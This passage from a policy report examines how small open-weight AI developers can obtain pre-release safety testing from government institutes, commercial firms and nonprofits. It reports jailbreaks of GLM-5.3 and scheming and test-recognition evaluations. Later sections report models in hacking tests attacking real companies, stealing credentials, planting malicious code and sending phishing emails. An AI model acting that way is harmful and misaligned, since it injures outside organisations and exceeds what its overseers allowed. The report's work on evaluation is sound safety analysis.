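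Few companies are this specific. Zhang found many vague labels, such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced", in the safety policies of 12 frontier developers, and three of the companies described no attacker. The startup Magic was more precise in 2024, when it worried about a model that could give someone as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million in computing.

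A description like Magic's helps the developer decide how hard to test. If a model solves a hacking challenge 3% of the time, five independent attempts give a 14% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give a 95% chance. The 95% figure is more realistic for an attacker with months to spend. In biology, the success rate of a single attempt may matter more, because someone without a laboratory can't easily tell which of 100 proposed procedures works.

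Threat modelling requires little beyond staff time. It can also show that a weak model would not help the imagined attacker with the hardest step. But developers can use it only to decide what to test, and mistakes about attackers will lead to the wrong tests.

### Safe tasks that need similar skills

A proxy task is a harmless exercise that requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. Anthropic and the Frontier Design Group tried this with Mythos 5.1 by asking five teams to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Each team paired a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to produce a plan. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists.

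The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from them. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without Mythos 5.1. These results suggest the model made up for much of the expertise the generalists lacked. However, Anthropic doesn't report on any teams that worked without it, and five teams are too few for a firm conclusion.

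A small developer could run something similar. At the $200 an hour assumed in the earlier budget, five biologists working 16 hours each would cost $16,000. Language model experts and graders would add to that, but nobody would need a secure laboratory or have to write down a dangerous procedure.

Some proxy tasks don't require human participants. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5 24 hours to plan a harmless $10,000 protein-design project. Each model had to produce 30 designs that would attach to one protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. In one run, the early Opus 5 abandoned the goal of telling the proteins apart and produced 17, and in another it produced none. Many automated biology tests had missed this difference in reliability, with Opus 5 matching or slightly beating Mythos 5. The experiment was very small, but it shows why a developer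 should include at least one long task.

Failing a proxy task is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the dangerous task requires the same skill and the developer has tried seriously to elicit it. Passing is less conclusive evidence that the model has the ability. For example, predicting how a harmless virus's shell will assemble is part of designing viruses, but Anthropic describes success at it as "necessary but insufficient" for such design.

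### Can a tester return only a verdict?

A developer could also send its model to a cleared tester, who would run it on an isolated network and report only whether it crossed an agreed threshold. Sharing the weights is easier for a developer that plans to publish them, because it has less to lose than a company with a closed model. The developer should also send a variant with refusals suppressed, and exact instructions for running both versions, so that the tester doesn't mistake a technical fault for a lack of knowledge in the model.

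No agency appears to offer this service to uncleared developers, but similar arrangements exist. NNSA checked the labels on Anthropic's nuclear prompts, and Dyno scores predictions against results that it keeps private. Spiez Laboratory had access to Apertus 1.5, but no separate verdict from the laboratory is public. According to RAND's *Canary*, RAND and METR have philanthropic funding to evaluate models before release, but RAND does not mention a way for small developers to apply or a role for cleared staff.

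The developer can't check a verdict that comes without details. A pass could mean that the model knows nothing dangerous, or that the tester spent only one afternoon on it. The tester can reduce this doubt without revealing secrets by publishing the number of experts, their hours, the settings and the method used to remove the model's refusals. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also published its experts' rating scales and scores, but not the scenarios they had developed. In an outside review of Anthropic's verdict on chemical and biological risks, MCNAIR still urged the company to work with third parties on new tests and independent risk assessments.

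The developer could also check whether the tester can distinguish weak models from strong ones. It could submit three models under code names: the release candidate, a weak older model, and a much stronger one that is already public. If the tester finds no difference between the weak and strong models, a pass for the release candidate means little. This would take more of the tester's time, but the developer wouldn't need to see any classified answers.

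Learning from a failure is harder. The developer could remove a broad range of material from the training data and try again, but would be guessing at the cause. Repeated submissions could also reveal the secret threshold, so the tester would probably limit them. Publishing a failed result might help an attacker if an earlier model trained on the same data is already available.

If a competent tester says that a model crosses a serious threshold, the developer has good reason to withhold the weights, even without an explanation. A pass is weaker evidence because the tester may have missed something. An explanation makes a failure easier to fix, so the developer and tester should agree beforehand on what kind the tester can give. NNSA's list of warning signs was useful to Anthropic because the agency wrote it at a classification level that allowed sharing.

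## Can a small developer get a government institute to test its model?

A small developer has good reason to ask a government AI institute for a test, because these institutes can bring in specialists with security clearance. But all the testing partners that the US institute has publicly named are large companies. The US and UK institutes have also published tests of open-weight models, though they ran the latest tests after release and chose models among the strongest available.

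### The agreements with large laboratories

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

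The agreements let CAISI test models before the public can use them, assess them after release and do other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. Any changes a company makes to its product as a result are voluntary.

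By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST doesn't break the figure down by developer or say how many were completed before release.

In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Most of its published work uses the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact for testing. Its job includes making voluntary agreements with private developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

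That description doesn't exclude startups or open-weight models, though a public university might not count as a private developer. But NIST gives no application form, entry criteria or waiting time there, and the only contact it lists is for the media. A small developer would have to write to the agency with no assurance of a reply. CAISI may have unannounced agreements, so the public list doesn't rule out that CAISI has tested a small developer's model before release.

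### A second route, for hacking only

A June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), appears to offer developers another way to have the government test a model. It required officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether the model's hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. If they do, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

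For a small developer, the first step would be much like a test that returns only a verdict. The order doesn't limit this to large companies, and it prohibits using the framework to create a mandatory licence.

A newcomer would struggle to use the White House framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished it by the August deadline. But the document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer without contacts in Washington couldn't look up how to apply or what it would have to hand over. It also might not know which agency to ask, because the order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge and gives NIST only a consulting role.

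The framework also suits staged releases better than open ones. The government's 30 days come before the model goes to trusted partners, while an open-weight developer often publishes to everyone at once. The developer could add a stage for trusted partners, but would then have to wait longer to publish. Also, a model below the hacking threshold could still be dangerous in biology or chemistry.

### Testing after release

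Once a developer publishes its weights, an institute can test the model without asking. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI downloaded it from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released the findings on 17 July.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models CAISI compared it with.

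CAISI left out some tests that matter for a release decision. It did not test a version of the model with refusals suppressed, although it noted that people can easily make one. Its biology test measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The much smaller Apertus team did test a version with refusals removed, so a government assessment isn't always more thorough than a developer's own.

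Z.ai is also far larger than a volunteer group, with revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value that had reached about $65 billion by July 2026.

Small developers can still use the results, because both of CAISI's main hacking tests are public. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. ExploitBench gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards a full attack. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% on the version of CTF-Archive that CAISI used and 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 65.6% and 57.2% for Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview.

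A small developer could run the same tests on its release candidate. If the model scored far below GLM-5.2 after serious elicitation, the developer would have good evidence that releasing it would add little to the risk of hacking. The developer would have to match CAISI's settings, though, because CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench using AISI's Inspect, and the original version may give different scores.

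### The United Kingdom and other countries

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some closed models before release, including GPT-6 Astra. Its post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how it chose open-weight models to test. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open model at hacking when it came out. It planned to test another Chinese model, Kimi K3, once the weights were public. The post doesn't explain how a developer could volunteer a model.

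AISI found that the two open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

The computing for these tests was cheap. One test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times. At advertised prices, each run cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, or about $460 and $12 for all ten. The expensive part is building the network and employing people who can interpret the results. An institute that already has both could test another model for little extra money.

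Published government tests elsewhere have also tended to use well-known models. In early 2025 the institutes of Singapore and Japan led a joint test of Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, with partners including South Korea and Canada. Both models were already public, and the main aim was to improve testing methods. Canada's institute opened in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, but it does so as a regulator, to check compliance or investigate serious risks. It is unclear whether any of these bodies would test a small developer's release candidate on request.

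### Tools, guidance and joint research

Free tools reach small developers most reliably because downloading them requires no approval. A student can use AISI's Inspect and enter CAISI's public hacking challenges on the same terms as OpenAI.

Written guidance is just as easy to get. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, they include giving an agent as little access as possible, limiting its network connections and having a way to shut it down quickly. A small team should follow this advice before it runs a hacking test, but it can't use the advice to judge whether the model is safe to release. Some of the practices, such as hiring independent auditors, also cost money that the team may not have.

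CAISI also does joint research with outside organisations, such as the data company Scale AI. Together they developed DualChem, a set of 600 questions about ordinary-looking chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale withholds the data to keep models from learning the answers, so a small developer would probably need Scale or CAISI to run the test.

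Nonprofits and universities have a better chance of joining research than of getting their own models tested. CAISI has a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined, and NIST is starting a programme that gives researchers access to a closed-off testing environment. The June executive order also told the White House budget office to look for grant money for AI tools that find software flaws. Taking part in any of these does not guarantee that anyone will test a group's own model before release.

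### Why institutes choose the strongest models

CAISI has very little money for its task. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, which implies a UK budget of around $80 million. CAISI carried out about 40 evaluations between August 2024 and May 2026, or about two a month. Its entire budget for that period would cover at most about $420,000 per evaluation, and it also has to pay for writing guidance and developing new tests.

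CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November CAISI still had no permanent head. An office in this position is unlikely to seek out more developers to serve.

CAISI's instructions also favour the strongest companies. Trump's AI Action Plan, as NIST summarises it, tasked CAISI with working with "leading American AI developers". A small American group may not count as leading, and a foreign group such as the Apertus team does not fit the description. The Apertus team could turn to Swiss state testers, but many countries have no equivalent.

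Arranging access also takes work. The executive order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and safeguards against misuse by insiders. Lawyers on both sides may need weeks to agree on these. An agreement with Google can cover many models over several years, while one with a university might cover a single release. A small developer may also lack staff with the security clearance to see the full results.

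Some of this could be simpler with an open-weight developer. A short standard contract could cover the few weeks before release and leave the developer free to publish afterwards. The institute would still have to protect an unreleased model from theft, especially if its tests showed the model was dangerous.

### Is this order of priority sensible?

Testing the strongest models first gives early warning of what weaker models may soon do. If open models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, tests of today's best closed models show roughly what people may soon be able to download. Software companies can use that time to fix flaws. Most small developers' models are also weaker than existing open models, so a full government test would usually find little marginal risk. An institute with a few dozen staff-weeks available would probably learn more from testing another frontier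 model than from testing a seven-billion-parameter model trained at a university.

But the same order of priority gives the earliest tests to closed models, which are easier to fix after release. If two models were equally dangerous, testing before release would therefore be more useful for the open one. NIST released the GLM-5.2 findings 31 days after the model became available to download. The results could help defenders and influence Z.ai's next model, but they came too late to influence the release of GLM-5.2.

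Government institutes have better reason to skip weak models than to test leading open models late. CAISI and AISI already test the leading open models, and doing so a month earlier would take about the same staff and computing. They would need early access to the weights, though. An American or British startup might well agree to that. Z.ai has much less reason to send an unreleased model to a US agency, so earlier testing would still miss many of the most capable open models, most of which are Chinese.

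Ranking models by general ability can also miss a specialised model that is dangerous in one subject. An institute would have to know what such a model was built for before deciding whether to test it.

Developers also need to know how far they can trust the result. AP reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI's staff were recently told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could change or suppress its findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money. CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Small developers therefore have fewer published scores to compare their own models with.

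### What a public testing queue would need

In a public testing queue, any developer could submit a release candidate and see when it would be tested. Suppose an institute has one team that tests a model every two weeks, or 26 a year. At $143,100 per test, the total from the earlier budget that includes outside specialists, a year of testing would cost about $3.7 million. That is more than a third of CAISI's budget but about 5% of the UK institute's. The team would also need to find suitable specialists for each test, which may be harder than getting the money.

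Waiting times rise sharply as the team gets busier. If requests arrive at random and every test takes the same time, the average wait before a test begins is ρ/(2(1 − ρ)) times the length of a test, where ρ is the share of the team's time in use. With 20 requests a year, ρ is 20/26 and the average wait is just over three weeks. Four more requests a year would raise the average wait to 12 weeks.

The institute would also need a rule for which models to test first. Testing them in the order they arrive is easy to explain, but a weak model could delay the testing of a much more capable one. Testing the most capable models first would reduce that risk, but the smallest developers might then never get their models tested.

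Extra testers could shorten the queue. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing federally funded research centres, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, into the executive order's testing process as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. The proposal is meant to check the NSA, which both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, but the centres could also test small developers' models if someone paid for the extra work.

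### A fixed response time

A deadline for the institute's answer would let a developer plan its release. The executive order limits the government's access to 30 days but doesn't require an answer. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model came out, so a month is realistic for mostly automated tests. Specialists in virology or chemistry might need longer.

To promise an answer within 30 days, the institute would have to leave its team idle for part of the year. The team in the example could take only about 18 requests a year to keep the average wait, including the two-week test, within 30 days. Some developers would still wait longer. Guaranteeing 30 days for everyone would require even more spare capacity, which is hard to defend in an agency already short of money.

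The institute would also have to decide what happens when it misses the deadline. If the developer may then publish, the deadline limits the delay but doesn't make the model any safer. If the developer must keep waiting, a staff shortage at the institute could block the release. Under a voluntary system the developer can publish anyway, but it should tell users that the institute didn't finish testing, so they don't assume the model passed.

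A staged release would make delays less of a problem. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should open models in tiers as evidence of safety builds up. A developer could give the model to a few trusted users while the institute tested it, and publish the weights only after seeing the results.

### An entry test

Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. No institute could examine them all, and many are slight variations on other models. A cheap entry test could pick out the few that need specialists. The developer would run public tests on a version of its model with refusals suppressed, and apply for a full test if the scores exceeded a published threshold. For hacking, the institute could use GLM-5.2's scores on CTF-Archive and ExploitBench to set that threshold. It could keep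 its real threshold secret as long as the published one was lower.

The entry test would need few false alarms. Suppose that 400 developers use it in a year, that eight of their models deserve a full test, and that the entry test catches seven of those and lets one dangerous model through. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the models that don't need a full test, the team gets 27 models but can handle only 26, so the queue keeps growing. If it wrongly flags only 2%, the team gets 15 models and can answer in about three and a half weeks on average.

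Developers who want to publish on time would also have a reason to put less effort into elicitation. They could then stay below the threshold without lying. The institute could discourage this by asking for the weights of a random sample of models and rerunning the tests itself.

Money could give developers a reason to cooperate. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the US government promise to pay American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, which he thinks would take tens of billions of dollars. Someone would have to check whether each model met the safety standard, so the scheme would need a testing service that small developers could use. But it would pay developers only after they delivered a model, so a volunteer group would still have to fund its own tests first.

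The US arrangements may change soon. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from October 2026 to recommend federal policy on subjects including cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Meanwhile, large companies are bringing in private evaluators, and Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn told AP that this leaves the purpose of government testing unclear. An obvious role for a government institute would be to test models for small developers that can't pay private evaluators.

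## What can outside testers and shared services provide?

Private organisations also test release candidates, and not only for the largest laboratories. Four of them examined Inkling before Thinking Machines Lab published the model's weights on 15 July 2026. Few other startups have described their outside testing in as much detail as the lab did.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines tested Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small. In its own tests, the company measured what the models knew about CBRN weapons and hacking, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. It also tried a broad range of harmful requests, giving the models software tools in some of these tests. A third set of tests paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

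Thinking Machines reports that the results in all three areas were in line with other open-weight models. It gives no scores for these tests, but the model card has figures for FORTRESS, which uses similar pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Inkling scored 78.0% on the harmful requests, the best of the six open models that the company compared. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was 0.4 points behind, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. On the harmless requests, Inkling scored 95.9%. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% on the harmful requests but only 55.1% on the harmless ones.

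The four outside organisations each had early access to Inkling and tested it for different problems. Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers, looked for answers that broke Thinking Machines' rules for the model. Handshake AI, which recruits specialists to help train and test models, examined how Inkling treated vulnerable users, including in conversations about suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, tried to draw out dangerous CBRN and cyber abilities. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that Inkling recognised when someone was testing it.

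The company also fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. The variants gave no new help and remained comparable to other open-weight models. Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes training the variants only to comply. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was probably more demanding because OpenAI also trained the models in dangerous skills.

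According to Thinking Machines, the outside testers supported its conclusion that Inkling added little marginal risk. It says they found no ability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk and, where they judged safeguards, no sign that Inkling's were meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. That is a weak standard, since one of those models scores 36.0% on FORTRESS. Inkling still sometimes complied with harmful requests framed as role-play or worded indirectly. The company recommends adding a filter such as Llama Guard, but an attacker can leave it out.

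The company's fuller account omits how long the testers had and what they cost. Apollo publishes summaries of many of its assessments, but in early August its *Scheming research* page listed only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, not Inkling. Readers therefore know who tested Inkling and for what, but can't tell how thorough the tests were.

If each of the four organisations had assigned two people for two weeks, their time would have cost $128,000 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier. Thinking Machines, which raised about $2 billion in 2025, could easily afford that, but a university group with free computing time and no cash could not. Inkling is therefore a better guide to what a rich startup can arrange than to what most small developers can.

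### Commercial firms

Commercial testers usually work for the developer whose model they test. Irregular, a security startup, builds simulated systems for models to attack. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have used it, and that its website also lists Google as a customer. Other firms offer more conventional security work. Academic projects can get commercial help too, as Apertus did when Orange Cyberdefense's Swiss branch tested version 1.5.

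For a basic misuse test, the testing firm needs only a way to send prompts to the model. A hacking test also requires software tools and enough computing power for long runs. A developer that wants to know the worst case also has to supply a version of the model with its refusals suppressed, or let the firm make one.

Gray Swan, an American AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to make AI agents break their rules. One in spring 2025, supported by AISI, offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. The prizes came to about ten cents per attempt, far less than a specialist would charge. But the contest tested whether people could get past the models' safeguards, which matters less for a model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

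### Nonprofit testers

Nonprofit testers can take on work that no developer pays for. METR, best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete, doesn't charge companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits from them. According to RAND, its Canary project with METR has funding from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme housed at TED. FAR.AI has raised more than $30 million and planned to double its staff over 18 months, according to its announcement *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*.

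Public bodies can also pay nonprofits or work with them to test models. FAR.AI's *From Discovery to Deployment* announces that FAR.AI will work with the European Commission, SaferAI and SecureBio to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from general-purpose models. A small developer's model could be tested under such an arrangement without the developer paying, but only if the Commission chose that model.

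The access a nonprofit needs depends on what it is testing. A tester can question a model and grade its answers without seeing inside it. In one assessment, SecureBio had two pre-release versions of a developer's models and ran the newer one through four sets of questions, ranging from general biology to troubleshooting work with agents that could be made into weapons. Some questions required the model to select every correct answer, and others asked for a written answer that SecureBio graded against a rubric.

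Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers need to look inside models to test for deception, because a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for giving testers the same access as employees, because the final version of a model reveals little about what happened during training or how the company uses its models internally.

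Small open developers have an advantage in getting outside testing. Outsiders don't need to negotiate a contract to study much of how Ai2 and the Apertus team trained their models. These models are also less capable than the ones Apollo is most worried about. The main constraint for these groups is how much time testers have.

A nonprofit can save time by reviewing a developer's methods instead of running the tests itself. METR did this for OpenAI's study of gpt-oss in 2025. A small developer could ask for a similar review of its test plan, which might take days instead of weeks. The reviewer could point out weak elicitation before the developer spent its budget, but couldn't confirm the results.

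### Shared benchmarks, public events and bounties

The MLCommons consortium offers a shared service, the AILuminate benchmark, which can grade a small developer's model on the same scale as those of large companies. Member organisations fund most of the consortium's work. The first results, in December 2024, included Ai2's OLMo, the only model in the group with a grade of "Poor". MLCommons pointed out that OLMo was a research model that Ai2 had not designed with safety in mind.

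Ai2 also took part in a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, described in *To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024). There, 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo and submitted evidence of them. A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged the reports, paid cash for those that showed a need for disclosure, and decided how to change the model's documentation. OLMo was already public, so the reports could improve what Ai2 told users but came too late to affect the original release.

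Bug bounties offer rewards over a longer period. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a new safeguard, and OpenAI used the same idea on a larger scale in its $500,000 contest for gpt-oss. If nobody finds anything, a bounty costs little apart from the staff needed to judge reports, which makes it attractive to a small developer with a little cash.

For an open model, rewarding evidence of a dangerous ability in the refusal-suppressed variant would be more useful than rewarding new jailbreaks. But the developer would have to give the variant to strangers before deciding whether the model was safe to publish. It could limit this risk by hosting the variant itself and inviting only vetted testers, but that would exclude most of the people who might otherwise take part.

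### SaferAI and GLM-5.2

Strong open models attract outside testers, but often after release. The nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which cites TechCrunch. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model.

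CAISI saw the model refuse most openly malicious requests but none of the longer tasks, probably because the requests were of different types. A developer could get a reassuring or a worrying refusal rate from the same model, depending on the test.

Opus 4.7's refusals also limit the comparison of abilities, because SaferAI couldn't measure how well Opus would have done on the unfinished benchmark, and outsiders can't remove a closed model's refusals.

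Irregular also tested GLM-5.2, on hardware it chose itself. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model often got through the early stages of an attack but failed to complete any challenge in a suite of long scenarios. Like CAISI, Irregular placed the model's overall hacking ability in a similar range to Claude Opus 4.6's. Including AISI, four organisations tested the model's hacking abilities after its release. Some repetition is useful because it can expose mistakes, but a few weeks of that effort could have gone to a release candidate that nobody else was going to test.

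Z.ai took more time over the next version, GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners helped evaluate the model during the delay. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues later used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

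The researchers who reported the weakness work for Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its own models closed, so an independent group should repeat their test. But if their figures are roughly right, the outside evaluators either missed the weakness in two weeks of testing or didn't persuade Z.ai to fix it. Better refusals would have stopped casual users at most. The partners apparently had no power over the more important decision of whether to publish a model with those abilities.

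### Too few testers and too little time

CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a few small groups that large companies now want to place inside their organisations. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of testers but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

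Apollo will have six people working at OpenAI for four months, or about 100 person-weeks. That is ten times the special

 time in the earlier budget for a small developer, and it should produce better evidence than the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. But those six people can't test an academic model during those months, and a small developer can't outbid OpenAI for them.

Funding new staff will help, but testers also need experience. Small developers could also save the specialists time by having their model running and their basic tests finished before the specialists arrive. If a tester still has too little time to reach a conclusion, it should decline to give one, as Apollo did in February 2026 when it declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

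### Payment and independence

A tester that depends on a developer for money has a reason not to disappoint it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, accepts that companies may pay evaluators, but only if the payment does not depend on the findings and the evaluator controls what it writes. Frontier AI companies should not own the evaluator or have other significant business with it. The letter also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them report disagreements.

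Inkling's programme shows that these conditions can be hard to meet. Meta, which makes competing models, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. Scale and Handshake AI also sell training data, so they may test models from developers who are also their customers. This doesn't show that either firm judged Inkling unfairly. Having four testers also helped, but each covered a different subject, so none could check another's work.

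*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the Forum's own members have close ties to the AI industry through their donors and staff. For example, a METR board member used to advise Transluce, and the head of another member organisation, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports similar attacks on some evaluators over their links to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research.

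The Forum has a longer standard for independence, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The standard also can't address an evaluator's fear of losing access to the company's next model because of a harsh report.

That fear should be weaker when the developer is small and publishes its weights, because the tester has little future business to lose and can download the next model without an invitation. The developer has more reason to worry about its tester, which may earn most of its income from the developer's largest competitors.

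### Limits on what testers can publish

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which thezvi quotes, is a useful model for a small developer's contract. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

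These terms depend on employees being willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

Testers sometimes have good reason to delay publication. Before GPT-5's release, FAR.AI found a way past all of its real-time safeguards and held back the details while OpenAI worked on the problem. Delay doesn't work as well for an open-weight model, because a tester that finds a serious weakness after release may never be able to publish the method safely. The developer should therefore arrange for testers to report problems early.

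### The Irregular incidents

Testing can harm people outside the test. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests at Irregular. The models were supposed to attack only simulated targets, but a set-up error had given them internet access.

Anthropic described three incidents. In one, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as an invented target, extracted login details and reached a live database. The second involved PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python software. In the third, a model scanned thousands of targets before breaking into a company through a flaw in how its website handled database requests. At least one organisation affected in these tests did not notice the intrusion, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking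 postmortem*.

The Next Web (2026) called Irregular a "single point of failure" because the three companies had all used it as their tester. It included OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in the same story, but The Record treats that as a separate case in which the agents did escape from a closed environment. Irregular made a similar distinction, telling Semafor (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026) that its own incidents did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That is a fair description of the cause, though it makes Irregular's responsibility clearer.

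Irregular later promised to keep checking its test environments and to have people review more of the models' actions. It also plans to publish guidance on secure testing. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular's account had no dates, didn't name anyone responsible for the changes and gave outsiders no way to verify them. The account also didn't give the total number of incidents.

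AISI also had an incident during a test that deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent phishing emails to its developers. AISI published the number and type of incidents and when it detected them, and it committed to an independent review. Other testers could learn more from AISI's disclosures than from Irregular's account.

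A small developer can avoid much of this danger by running hacking tests on machines with no connection to the internet. It can also give invented targets addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. Using these addresses would prevent the kind of mix-up that led to an attack on a real company, but may also make it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested. If the developer uses more realistic names to avoid this, it should still block the connection. A contract with an outside tester should settle who watches the model, who can stop it, and who contacts the victims if something goes wrong.

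### Paying for tests together

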